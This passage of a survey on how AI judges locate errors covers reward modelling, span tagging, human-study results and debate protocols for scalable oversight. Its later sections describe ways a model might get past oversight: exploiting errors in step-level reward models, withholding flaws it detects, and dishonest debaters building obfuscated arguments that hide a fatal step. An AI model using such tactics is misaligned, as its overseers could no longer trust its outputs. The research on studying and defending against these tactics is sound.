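Zhang and colleagues then kept only the solutions for which the continuations and the AI judge agreed on where the error was. This removed about 60% of the data, but training on the rest worked about as well as training on all of the AI judge's labels. A 7-billion-parameter judge trained on a larger filtered set of 1.5 million solutions reached an average F1 of 73.5, compared with 61.9 for GPT-4o. On the hardest problems, it located more errors than GPT-4o (55% compared with 45%) while raising fewer false alarms, passing 83% of correct solutions compared with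 66%.

Ding and colleagues tried to correct the labels from continuations without using a stronger judge. They used problems that the labelling model could usually solve and allowed for the error being up to two steps before where the search found it. For those steps, they divided the success rate of the continuations by the model's success rate on the whole problem. If the model solves a problem 80% of the time but succeeds in only 40% of continuations from a given step, that step gets a label of 0.5 instead of 1.

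Training on these labels raised the average F1 of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 19.9 to 59.1, slightly above the 56.5 from training on human labels. On the hardest problems, the two trained judges had almost the same F1, but Ding and colleagues' judge located more of the errors (38%, against 30% for the judge trained on human labels) and wrongly flagged many more correct solutions (it passed 53%, against 86%).

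### Training on marked spans

Fine-tuning on marked text can help a model find the right places and set more accurate boundaries. When Lin and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on altered peer reviews, its span F1 rose by 56 points when boundaries had to match exactly and by 40 when any overlap counted. Roughly 40 points of the exact-match gain therefore came from marking the right places and fewer wrong ones, and the other 16 from more accurate boundaries. After the same training, a model with only 3 billion parameters reached an exact-match F1 of 0.79, compared with 0.46 for GPT-5.2 without the training.

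The skill carried over to reviews from a different conference and to errors inserted by different models. Training also cut the false alarm rate on whole reviews from about 36% to 4%, judging from the published precision and recall. But the unaltered reviews in that test had passed a filter meant to exclude unreliable ones, and the false alarm rate on authentic reviews was 22%.

Fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce the annotators' answer, but it doesn't directly measure how much its spans overlap with theirs. Reinforcement learning can use that overlap as the reward. The model writes several complete answers to the same item, a program scores each against the annotated spans, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. An answer that marks eight words of a ten-word error and nothing else gets an F1 of 0.89. The model can also learn to reason before it answers, even though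 the annotators supplied only spans.

Error-free texts cause trouble for this reward. By the usual convention, marking nothing in a clean text earns the full reward of 1, while even a good attempt on a flawed text may earn much less. Suppose the model thinks a text is flawed with probability p, and its marks earn an average F1 of f when it is. Marking something earns pf on average and marking nothing earns 1 − p, so marking pays only if

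p > 1 / (1 + f).

If f is 0.4, the model has to assign a probability above 71% to the text being flawed before it marks anything. A model that is bad at locating errors therefore learns to report fewer of them, even when there is good evidence that they exist.

One remedy is to give a correct "no errors" a smaller reward, w, which changes the threshold to w / (w + f). If w and f are both 0.4, the model should mark something whenever a flaw is more likely than not. Setting w too low would encourage false alarms. The average reward could also rise just because the model has learned when to answer "no errors", so researchers need to report span F1 on flawed texts separately from the false alarm rate.

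### Constraining what the judge can write

Štulc and Drchal prevent unusable locations by having the model copy the text and put tags around the errors, while software restricts what it can write. At each token, the software allows only the next part of the original text or a valid tag. If the text is "25% of $48 is $14", the model can put a tag before "$14", but it can't change the number to "$12". Each span's position is certain, even if the same words appear elsewhere, and an empty tag can show where something is missing.

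Without this constraint, models given the same instructions changed the text in 34.6% of their outputs, which made their marks unusable. The constraint reduced unusable outputs to 0.01%. Its effect on F1 depended on how well a model copied text without it. The smallest Gemma 4 model's F1 for finding names in news sentences rose from 11 to 56, while the largest model's F1 for translation errors rose only from 13.9 to 14.0.

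Constrained tagging mainly fixes malformed answers. It doesn't help a model judge whether an error is minor or major, and the largest Gemma's F1 for translation errors would have been 34 if severity didn't count. Tagging may also lead the model to mark too much, since it has to decide whether to mark each phrase as it copies the text. Compared with a method in which models list the spans and quote some context, tagging missed fewer annotated spans but proposed more spans on five of the six datasets.

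The method also needs token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. Copying the whole text can also take many more tokens than listing spans. On long legal passages, models without reasoning wrote 3.6 times as many.

### Lists of errors to look for

A more detailed prompt can make a judge find more errors but also mark more correct words as wrong. In an example from *Rubric-as-Experts* (Xu, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a translation from Chinese turns the cultural backgrounds of China and the West into "the cultural context of the Midwest". With no list of error types in the prompt, the judge marked 11% of the wrong words. With a list of moderate length, it marked 78% of them, and 88% of the words it marked were wrong. With the full list, it marked all the wrong words, but only 31% of the words it marked were wrong.

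Xu and colleagues therefore trained small classifiers to choose a list for each translation. One classifier picks up to three of seven broad categories, such as accuracy or terminology. Another identifies translations that are probably correct, which skip the remaining checks. The judge examines the rest with a short list. If a third classifier decides that this isn't enough, the judge tries again with a longer list.

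The table shows word-level results for Qwen3-8B on Chinese–English translations.

| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No list | 18% | 54% | 27 |
| Short list for every translation | 15% | 66% | 24 |
| Full list for every translation | 11% | 77% | 19 |
| List chosen for each translation | 22% | 70% | 34 |

The lists helped the judge find more of the wrong words. But when the judge used them on every translation, it made so many false marks that F1 fell below the result with no list. The classifiers brought F1 back up, mostly by reducing those false marks. The classifier that detects correct translations was conservative, accepting as correct only 32% of the error-free translations and 6% of the flawed ones.

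Choosing the right list seems to require training. When Qwen3-8B chose its own list, F1 rose to 30 for Chinese–English but stayed at 21 for English–German, where the trained classifiers reached 33. The classifiers were trained on annotations made for the same competition as the test, so their choices may reflect those annotators' habits as well as which errors are likely in general.

### Choosing the answer that agrees best with the others

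A judge that marks slightly different spans each time can answer several times, and a program can keep the answer most similar to the rest. This is a form of minimum Bayes risk decoding. With N answers S₁ to S_N, the program scores each one by its average overlap with the others,

agreement(Sᵢ) = Σ F1(Sᵢ, Sⱼ) / (N − 1), summed over all j other than i,

and returns the answer with the highest score.

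Suppose a judge checks a translation with three suspicious phrases three times. It marks the first and second phrases in one run, the first and third in another, and all three in the final run. A majority vote between whole answers would have no winner because all three answers differ. The program instead keeps the answer with the highest average F1 against the others, which is the final one, at 0.80 compared with 0.65 for each of the first two. This method can remove random variation in boundaries and discard stray marks, but it can't find an error that every run missed or, as with repeated verdicts, remove a mistake that most runs share.

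Empty answers cause the same problem here as in reinforcement learning. Suppose four of ten runs mark nothing, and the other six mark errors but have an average F1 of 0.4 with one another. Each empty answer scores 1 against the other three empty answers and 0 against the six marked ones, for an average of 0.33. Each marked answer averages 0.22. The program would return "no errors" even though most runs marked one. It could avoid this by first taking a majority vote on whether the text contains an error, then choosing only among answers that match the result.

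### Reading a model's internal signals

A probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. To locate errors, the probe estimates the probability that each token is part of a false statement, and a program joins neighbouring high-scoring tokens into spans. The language model needs no further training, but researchers need access to its activations and texts with marked errors to train the probe.

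Preiß (2025), in *Hallucination Detection with the Internal Layers of LLMs*, built probes that learn how much weight to give each layer of a model. For whole texts, the probes reached an F1 of up to 0.82 on one benchmark but did not generalize well to others. On the marked errors in ReFACT, they labelled up to 96% of tokens correctly, which is easy when few tokens are wrong, but did not locate the false spans precisely.

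Probes might still find errors that a model doesn't report. Saunders and colleagues suspected that their models detected some flaws without reporting them, and a probe could detect such knowledge directly. But on ReFACT, neither probes nor models that answered questions about the text were reliable at finding small false details.

The two approaches also have different evidence. Most language models process text from left to right, so the activations at a token reflect only the text up to that point. In the earlier tank example, a probe applied at step 3, which gives the wrong capacity, can't use the negative volume that appears in step 9. It may instead give a high score to step 9, where the error shows up, rather than step 3, where it began. A model that answers after reading the whole solution can work backwards from step 9, though it may also choose step 9 as the location of the error.

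A useful comparison would test a probe and a direct question on the same model and texts, with the probe's threshold set to give both the same false alarm rate. If the probe then marked real errors that the model's answers missed, the model's activations would contain information about the location of errors that its answers omit. Preiß compared the new probes with other probes, which shows which classifier works best on the activations but not whether the model's answers omit information that the activations contain.

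## What scalable oversight needs from localization

A verdict alone can be enough for choosing among answers or deciding which ones to withhold. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) had a model write 96 solutions to each grade-school problem and used a second model's scores to choose among them. The best version of the system got 12.7% of final answers wrong. When it could decline 30% of the questions, it got 2.7% of the rest wrong. So out of every 100 questions, it declined about 11 of the 13 it would have got wrong and about 19 it would have got right.

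A verdict can also determine what a person reads. Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024), in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, found that evaluators could save up to 24% of their budget by skipping translations in which an AI judge marked no errors, while barely changing the results of the evaluation. A few missed errors matter little when comparing translation systems, but a hospital that published the skipped translations would publish any errors the judge had missed.

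For decisions like these, the judge's estimate of the chance that an answer is flawed matters more than the flaw's location. Suppose that releasing a flawed answer costs a company 50 times as much as having someone review it, and that a review always finds the flaw. The company should then order a review whenever the chance of a flaw is above 2%, wherever the flaw might be. To follow that rule, it needs a calibrated judge, which means that when the judge gives answers a 2% chance of being flawed, about 2% of them are.

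Repairing an answer, training a model on its individual steps and confirming that a reported error is real all require knowing where the error is. Being given the location helped PaLM 2 correct its answers, but most correction systems at WMT25 made translations with marked errors worse. For human checking and for training, the consequences of a wrong location matter a lot.

### People who check marked errors

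Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *QE4PE*, tested whether marked errors help professional translators correct machine translations. Of the 42 translators in the study, 24 did the main editing, half of them into Italian and half into Dutch. They all worked on the same 64 English documents, a mix of social media posts and biomedical abstracts. The researchers divided them by working speed and then assigned them at random to four conditions, with three translators per condition in each language:

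- no highlights
- highlights from xCOMET-XXL
- highlights where the translation model had been uncertain about its own wording
- highlights on text that at least two of three other translators had changed, as a near-ideal case.

No kind of highlighting, not even the near-ideal kind, made the translators consistently faster. Speed depended more on the individual translator, and also on the type of text. Compared with their own later work without highlights, two-thirds of the translators were slower with highlights on biomedical texts (up to twice as slow), and two-thirds were faster on social media posts (up to three times as fast). Sarti and colleagues suspect that translators stop to check the terminology when a medical term is highlighted, but can quickly fix a clumsy phrase in a post.

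The highlights did change what translators edited. The table shows the percentage of characters they changed inside and outside the highlighted text. The "without" columns show the percentages for translators who worked on the same passages but saw no highlights. The figures for other text are estimates from the published ratios.

| | Highlighted text, with | Without | Other text, with | Without |
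|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian, near-ideal | 37% | 18% | 8% | 3% |
| Italian, xCOMET-XXL | 28% | 14% | 14% | 4% |
| Dutch, near-ideal | 26% | 28% | 6% | 11% |
| Dutch, xCOMET-XXL | 24% | 28% | 7% | 12% |

Italian translators with highlights changed more text, even where nothing was highlighted. Dutch translators with highlights changed the highlighted text about as much as they would have without highlights, but changed only about half as much of the rest. They may have paid less attention to unmarked text, which would be a problem if the highlights missed an error. However, each condition had three translators, so one unusually strict or lenient editor could shift these figures a lot.

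Editing improved the translations in every condition, and overall quality scores differed little between conditions. But translators with highlights corrected 16% to 20% more of the 13 critical errors that the researchers had planted, such as a negated statement or a changed number. Most of these translators still said the highlights hadn't helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed. One called them "more of an eye distraction", and some ignored them and checked every sentence.

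Professional translators can do that because they read both languages, but scalable oversight is about people who can't. *Should I Share this Translation?* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025) studied a group closer to that situation. The study showed 20 Spanish translations of COVID-19 guidance to 73 English speakers who knew little or no Spanish. Participants decided whether each translation was safe to share or needed a bilingual reviewer, first without help and then with one of four kinds of help.

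| | Final decisions correct | Changed from right to wrong | Stayed wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted errors (xCOMET-XXL) | 64.7% | 10.0% | 25.6% |
| Written assessment (Llama 3 70B) | 69.3% | 13.3% | 18.1% |
| Translation back into English | 71.6% | 7.2% | 21.1% |
| Questions answered from both texts | 76.5% | 7.8% | 15.3% |

Highlights were the only kind of help that didn't significantly improve decisions. They marked Spanish words, which participants couldn't read, so participants could see that something might be wrong but not what it was. The most successful help was a table of questions about the English text, each answered once from the original and once from a machine translation of the Spanish back into English. If the translation had changed an isolation period from 14 days to 4, the table would show "14 days" next to "4 days". This also locates the error, in a form that an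 English speaker can check, so the result for highlights isn't much of an argument against localization. That result may also reflect the poor accuracy of xCOMET-XXL's highlights, which the study can't separate from the effect of participants not being able to read Spanish.

Zouhar and colleagues looked more closely at how people use imperfect marks. Professional translators assessed English–German translations in which GPT-4 had already marked errors, and they could delete, change or add marks. The prompt led GPT-4 to mark too much rather than too little, and it marked 1.5 errors per segment. The translators ended up with 1.6, compared with 0.45 for a group that started from unmarked text. They also gave the translations a lower average score, 76.7 out of 100 compared with the unaided group's 81.8. Some of the extra marks must be real errors that the unaided group overlooked, but the translators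 may also have kept doubtful marks. The GPT-4 marks saved them little time, as they took 52 seconds per segment and the unaided group took 58.

The researchers also garbled some passages and deliberately left them unmarked. Translators who started from GPT-4's marks still found 71% of the garbled passages, compared with 56% for the unaided group, so they were still checking unmarked text. But their scores were less reliable. They scored the garbled version below the intact one 76% of the time, compared with 86% for the unaided group. The omissions also reduced their trust in GPT-4. They accepted 84% of its marks in the documents just before a garbled passage and 73% in the documents just after, although there is no reason to think the later marks were worse.

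#### When a wrong location is worse than none

Suppose a supervisor knows that one step in a 40-step derivation is wrong, and can check any step in two minutes. Checking the steps in order until the error is found takes 41 minutes on average. If a judge names a step and is right 60% of the time, the supervisor can check that step first and search the others only if it is correct. This takes 18 minutes on average, so even a judge that often names the wrong step can cut the average search time by more than half.

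A supervisor who can't check the steps and trusts the judge will change a correct step 40% of the time and leave the real error in place. This supervisor would do better being told only whether the derivation contains an error, and could then send it back or find an expert. The people who worked with CriticGPT were better placed because they could read the code and remove false bug reports.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found something similar in an experiment with 308 people. Explanations made participants more likely to rely on an AI's answers, whether those answers were right or wrong. Sources, which they could use to verify the answers, made them rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones. The explanations defended answers rather than criticizing them, so the parallel with error locations is loose, but the result suggests that a detailed claim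 can persuade people without helping them check it.

### Rewards for steps

A wrong location can also mislead a model in training. Outcome supervision rewards a model for reaching the right final answer, while process supervision gives it feedback on each step. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues made the first thorough comparison of the two on a language task. A 70-billion-parameter model that learned only from final answers got 23.5% of the problems wrong, and one that learned to imitate human-written solutions got 22.3% wrong. Their reasoning differed more, because 19.8% of the first model's correct answers came from solutions with a wrong step, compared with 11.4% of the second's.

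Adding reward models lowered both figures. With the best purely outcome-based training, 12.4% of solutions with correct answers still contained a wrong step, compared with 3.8% when the rewards came from a reward model trained on human step labels. These figures are rough because raters often disagreed. The 12.4% would be 2.1% if both raters had to find an error and 22.8% if one was enough.

Surprisingly, a reward model trained only on final answers gave scores that agreed better with the human step labels than with the final-answer labels it had trained on. Perhaps checking the steps was the easiest way for it to predict whether the answer would be right. Training against that reward model lowered the share of right-answer solutions with a wrong step to 5.5%.

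Lightman and colleagues found a clearer advantage for process supervision in 2023, on harder problems. They trained small reward models on between 1 and 200 solutions per problem, and step labels gave better results than outcome labels at every amount of data. A large reward model supplied the step labels, so in effect an AI judge was locating the errors. Lightman and colleagues warn that the comparison with outcome labels from final-answer checking favors process supervision, because many solutions in the MATH collection reach the right answer through bad reasoning. Process supervision also gave better results when the large reward model supplied the outcome labels.

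#### How a misplaced label spreads

Uesato and colleagues' annotators marked only the first major mistake in each solution. Steps before it were labeled "correct", and that step and all later ones were labeled "incorrect". One misplaced mark can therefore produce several wrong labels. In the earlier tank example, step 3 gives the wrong capacity and step 9 gives a negative volume of water. If the annotator marks step 9 instead of step 3, the six steps from 3 to 8 are wrongly labeled "correct".

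Training on those labels rewards a model for the wrong capacity and penalizes it for the step that revealed the mistake. The model could learn to leave out calculations that might expose a contradiction. An outcome reward is much cruder, since it gives the whole solution zero, including the sound steps, but it doesn't reward the mistake.

Occasional misplacement does less harm than a consistent bias. If the judge blames step 3 in 60% of such solutions and step 9 in the others, it labels the wrong capacity "correct" only 40% of the time and the right capacity nearly always. Training still teaches the model to prefer the right capacity, but more slowly. A judge that always blames the step where an error surfaces gives the model no signal to change step 3. The models that Srivatsa and colleagues tested tended to blame that later step when students had misread a question.

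Training also selects for steps that exploit a judge's weaknesses. In one of Uesato and colleagues' methods, the model generates 96 versions of each step, keeps the one with the highest score and later learns to imitate it. If 50 of the versions are wrong and each has an independent 3% chance of fooling the judge, at least one will fool it 78% of the time. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that models can exploit such errors in step-level reward models without reasoning any better.

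Two later papers try to avoid the problem in opposite ways. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) replaces the learned judge with a program that checks whether each operation's result fits its declared type. The program identifies exactly which step failed a check, but it can catch only errors that the types rule out. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a judge by rewarding only correct verdicts, and reports that the judge also gets better at checking individual steps. The reasoning is that a judge reaches the right verdict more often when it checks steps accurately.

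That would help anyone who has many verdicts but few step labels. But it depends on the steps determining the outcome, and on the judge having no easier way to predict that outcome. Of the three judges Zhang and colleagues compared, the one that learned from sampled continuations was the best at choosing solutions, but it located few errors in hard problems.

### How debate narrows a dispute

In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, one AI defends an answer, another attacks it, and a person decides which is right. The attacking AI looks for the error, so the person doesn't have to find it. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, in which an AI has written a large pull request. The reviewing AI claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The coding AI defends the function by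 tracing it step by step. The reviewing AI disputes one step, a call to a library function. The coding AI cites the library's documentation, and the reviewing AI replies that the production system runs a different version of the library. The person now only has to look up a version number.

Like the binary search described earlier, debate can narrow a long argument quickly, but only if the opponent picks the right part each time. Debate therefore still needs localization, but from the opponent instead of the judge.

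Even after finding a flawed step, a judge may not know whether the final answer is correct, since flawed reasoning can still reach the right answer. The judge in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) had to make that judgment, so after spotting a flaw it might still have to work out the right answer itself. That is much harder than recognizing the flaw, and it removes some of debate's theoretical advantage.

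People seem to judge somewhat better after reading a debate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with 507 people in total. In the main one, participants chose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific development, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41% to 58%. It didn't improve (51% before, 49% after) when a single AI argued for one of the statements. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance.

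An accuracy of 58% is not far above a coin flip. The experiment also doesn't test the main idea behind debate, because the debaters argued freely for three short rounds without narrowing the dispute to a claim the reader could check.

### Flaws that neither side can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes the obfuscated arguments problem, which came up when people debated physics questions in front of human judges. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Both debaters could detect the error, because they knew the conclusion was wrong, but neither could say which step was at fault.

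Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number designed to be hard to factor. A fast test shows that it isn't prime. A dishonest debater claims that it has no smaller factors, and supports this with two subclaims, that it has no factor below some number X and that it has none above X. At least one subclaim must be false, but if an honest debater could always tell which, they could use that ability to factor the number. Splitting the range further doesn't help, because nearly all the narrower subclaims are true.

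Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to fool a judge, since the honest debater could explain that factoring a number is much harder than testing whether it is prime. The physics arguments worried them more, because they looked like honest ones. To build such an argument, the dishonest debater adds a plausible subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely if it's wrong, argues that the subclaim supports the answer, and repeats this many times. If the answer is wrong, some of the subclaims will be false, but the debater doesn't need to know which.

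Random spot checks rarely catch a single flaw in a long argument. If an argument has 10,000 steps and one flaw, a judge who checks 100 steps at random has a 1% chance of checking the flawed step. In the other 99% of cases, every step the judge checks is correct, just as it would be in an honest argument.

The judge also can't reject every long argument when the opponent insists that there is a flaw somewhere, because honest arguments can be long too, and a dishonest opponent can say the same thing about them. Barnes and Christiano wrote out parts of two honest arguments, and each had about 30 claims with less than half of it expanded. If a judge is 99% sure of each of 30 claims and the doubts are independent, the judge should be only 74% sure that all of them hold. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust an argument only if it is small enough for a random search to find a flaw,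 or robust enough to survive a few errors. They doubted that many important decisions have arguments like that.

### Probabilities in place of a location

Prover-estimator debate, a protocol from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, makes the opponent's job easier. The opponent, called the estimator, no longer has to name the false subclaim and only has to estimate how likely each one is to be true.

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives a probability that the right answer is yes.
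2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. Alice gains if Bob's new numbers imply a change in the direction Alice named, and loses if they imply the opposite.
5. Alice picks one subclaim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat. At the last level, a person's judgement takes the place of Bob's new numbers.

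With k levels left to go, the reward in step 4 is

reward = ρ^(−k) × a × (v − p).

Here p is Bob's earlier probability for the claim, and a is 1 if Alice called it too low, −1 if too high and 0 if about right. To get v, the protocol draws one combination of true and false subclaims from Bob's new distribution and sets v to 1 if the claim follows from it and 0 if it doesn't. The number ρ limits how sensitive an argument can be. Later rounds count for more, so an honest Alice can make up earlier losses once Bob has to acknowledge the truth. Bob's reward is the negative of Alice's.

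Now suppose that Alice's claim needs all ten of its subclaims to be true and that exactly one is false, but neither Alice nor Bob knows which. Bob can say that the main claim is false and that each subclaim is 90% likely to be true. Whichever subclaim Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only 10 points. If Alice hides the flaw in the same way at the next level, Bob will be off by about 1 point. Alice can't find a large error to exploit and earns very little, even though Bob never located the flaw.

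But the same reply also works against an honest argument. If all ten subclaims are true, a dishonest Bob can still say that one of them is false, and the probability he gives each subclaim will be only 10 points off. Alice therefore needs an argument that doesn't depend on every subclaim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if errors of at most ε in the probabilities of the subclaims can change the probability of the conclusion by at most ρ × ε. An argument that needs all ten subclaims has a ρ of 10.

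By contrast, if two-thirds of studies support a drug, Bob can overturn the claim that most do only by casting doubt on a sixth of all the studies, which is a quarter of the supporting ones. If he spreads that doubt evenly, he introduces an error of 25 percentage points on each supporting study, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are. Alice can easily exploit an error of that size.

#### What the protocol guarantees

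Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two things about a debate with d levels. If Alice has a stable argument and knows the right answer to every subclaim, honesty earns Alice at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever Bob does. And for any strategy Alice might use, some Bob with comparable computing power can hold Alice's average payoff to

(probability that Alice's answer is right) / ρ^(d+1) + η,

where η can be as small as Bob's computing budget allows. Alice therefore does best by answering correctly. The second guarantee doesn't depend on stability. An unstable argument can lead the protocol to reject a true claim, but it doesn't make false claims pay.

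The assumptions are demanding. Bob's computation grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each level. That factor is about 33,000 for five subclaims and more than a billion for ten. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but it constructs Bob using the correct answers, so nobody could train a model that way. The guarantees are also averages over many questions, and they assume the person's final judgement is correct. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an earlier definition of stability that broke the main theorem.

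The protocol doesn't cover many mathematical proofs, because one wrong step can invalidate the whole argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could write machine-checkable proofs for mathematical subclaims and keep debate for claims that rest on many pieces of evidence. The protocol also doesn't protect the long honest arguments that concerned Barnes and Christiano. If such an argument needs every step, a dishonest Bob can still spread doubt thinly across its steps.

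#### Picking a subclaim at random

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a later, simpler protocol with stronger guarantees. Alice breaks the claim into subclaims and says which are true. If the argument is more sensitive than ρ allows, Alice loses at once. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities that depend only on the argument's structure, and the debate continues from there until a person judges the last claim. Bob doesn't need to know, or even guess, which subclaim is false.

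In the drug example, if Alice says that two-thirds of the studies support the claim when no majority does, at least a quarter of the studies on her list don't belong there, so a random pick has at least a 25% chance of hitting one. Over d levels, the chance of catching a false answer is at least 1/ρ^d, where ρ is 4 in this example. If there are three levels and each claim splits into 99 subclaims, there are 970,299 claims at the bottom. A single debate still has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false answer, and about 190 debates will catch it at least 95% of the time. Unlike the earlier guarantee, this one holds for each individual question.

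Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if the only way to learn what the person would say about a claim is to ask, and that the number of questions has to grow in proportion to ρ^d. A debater that could predict the person's judgements would not face that limit and could go straight to the false subclaim. This ability matters most for close calls. If Alice says that 50 of 99 studies support the drug, one mistaken entry overturns the claim, and a Bob that can't tell which entry it is has to check all 50.
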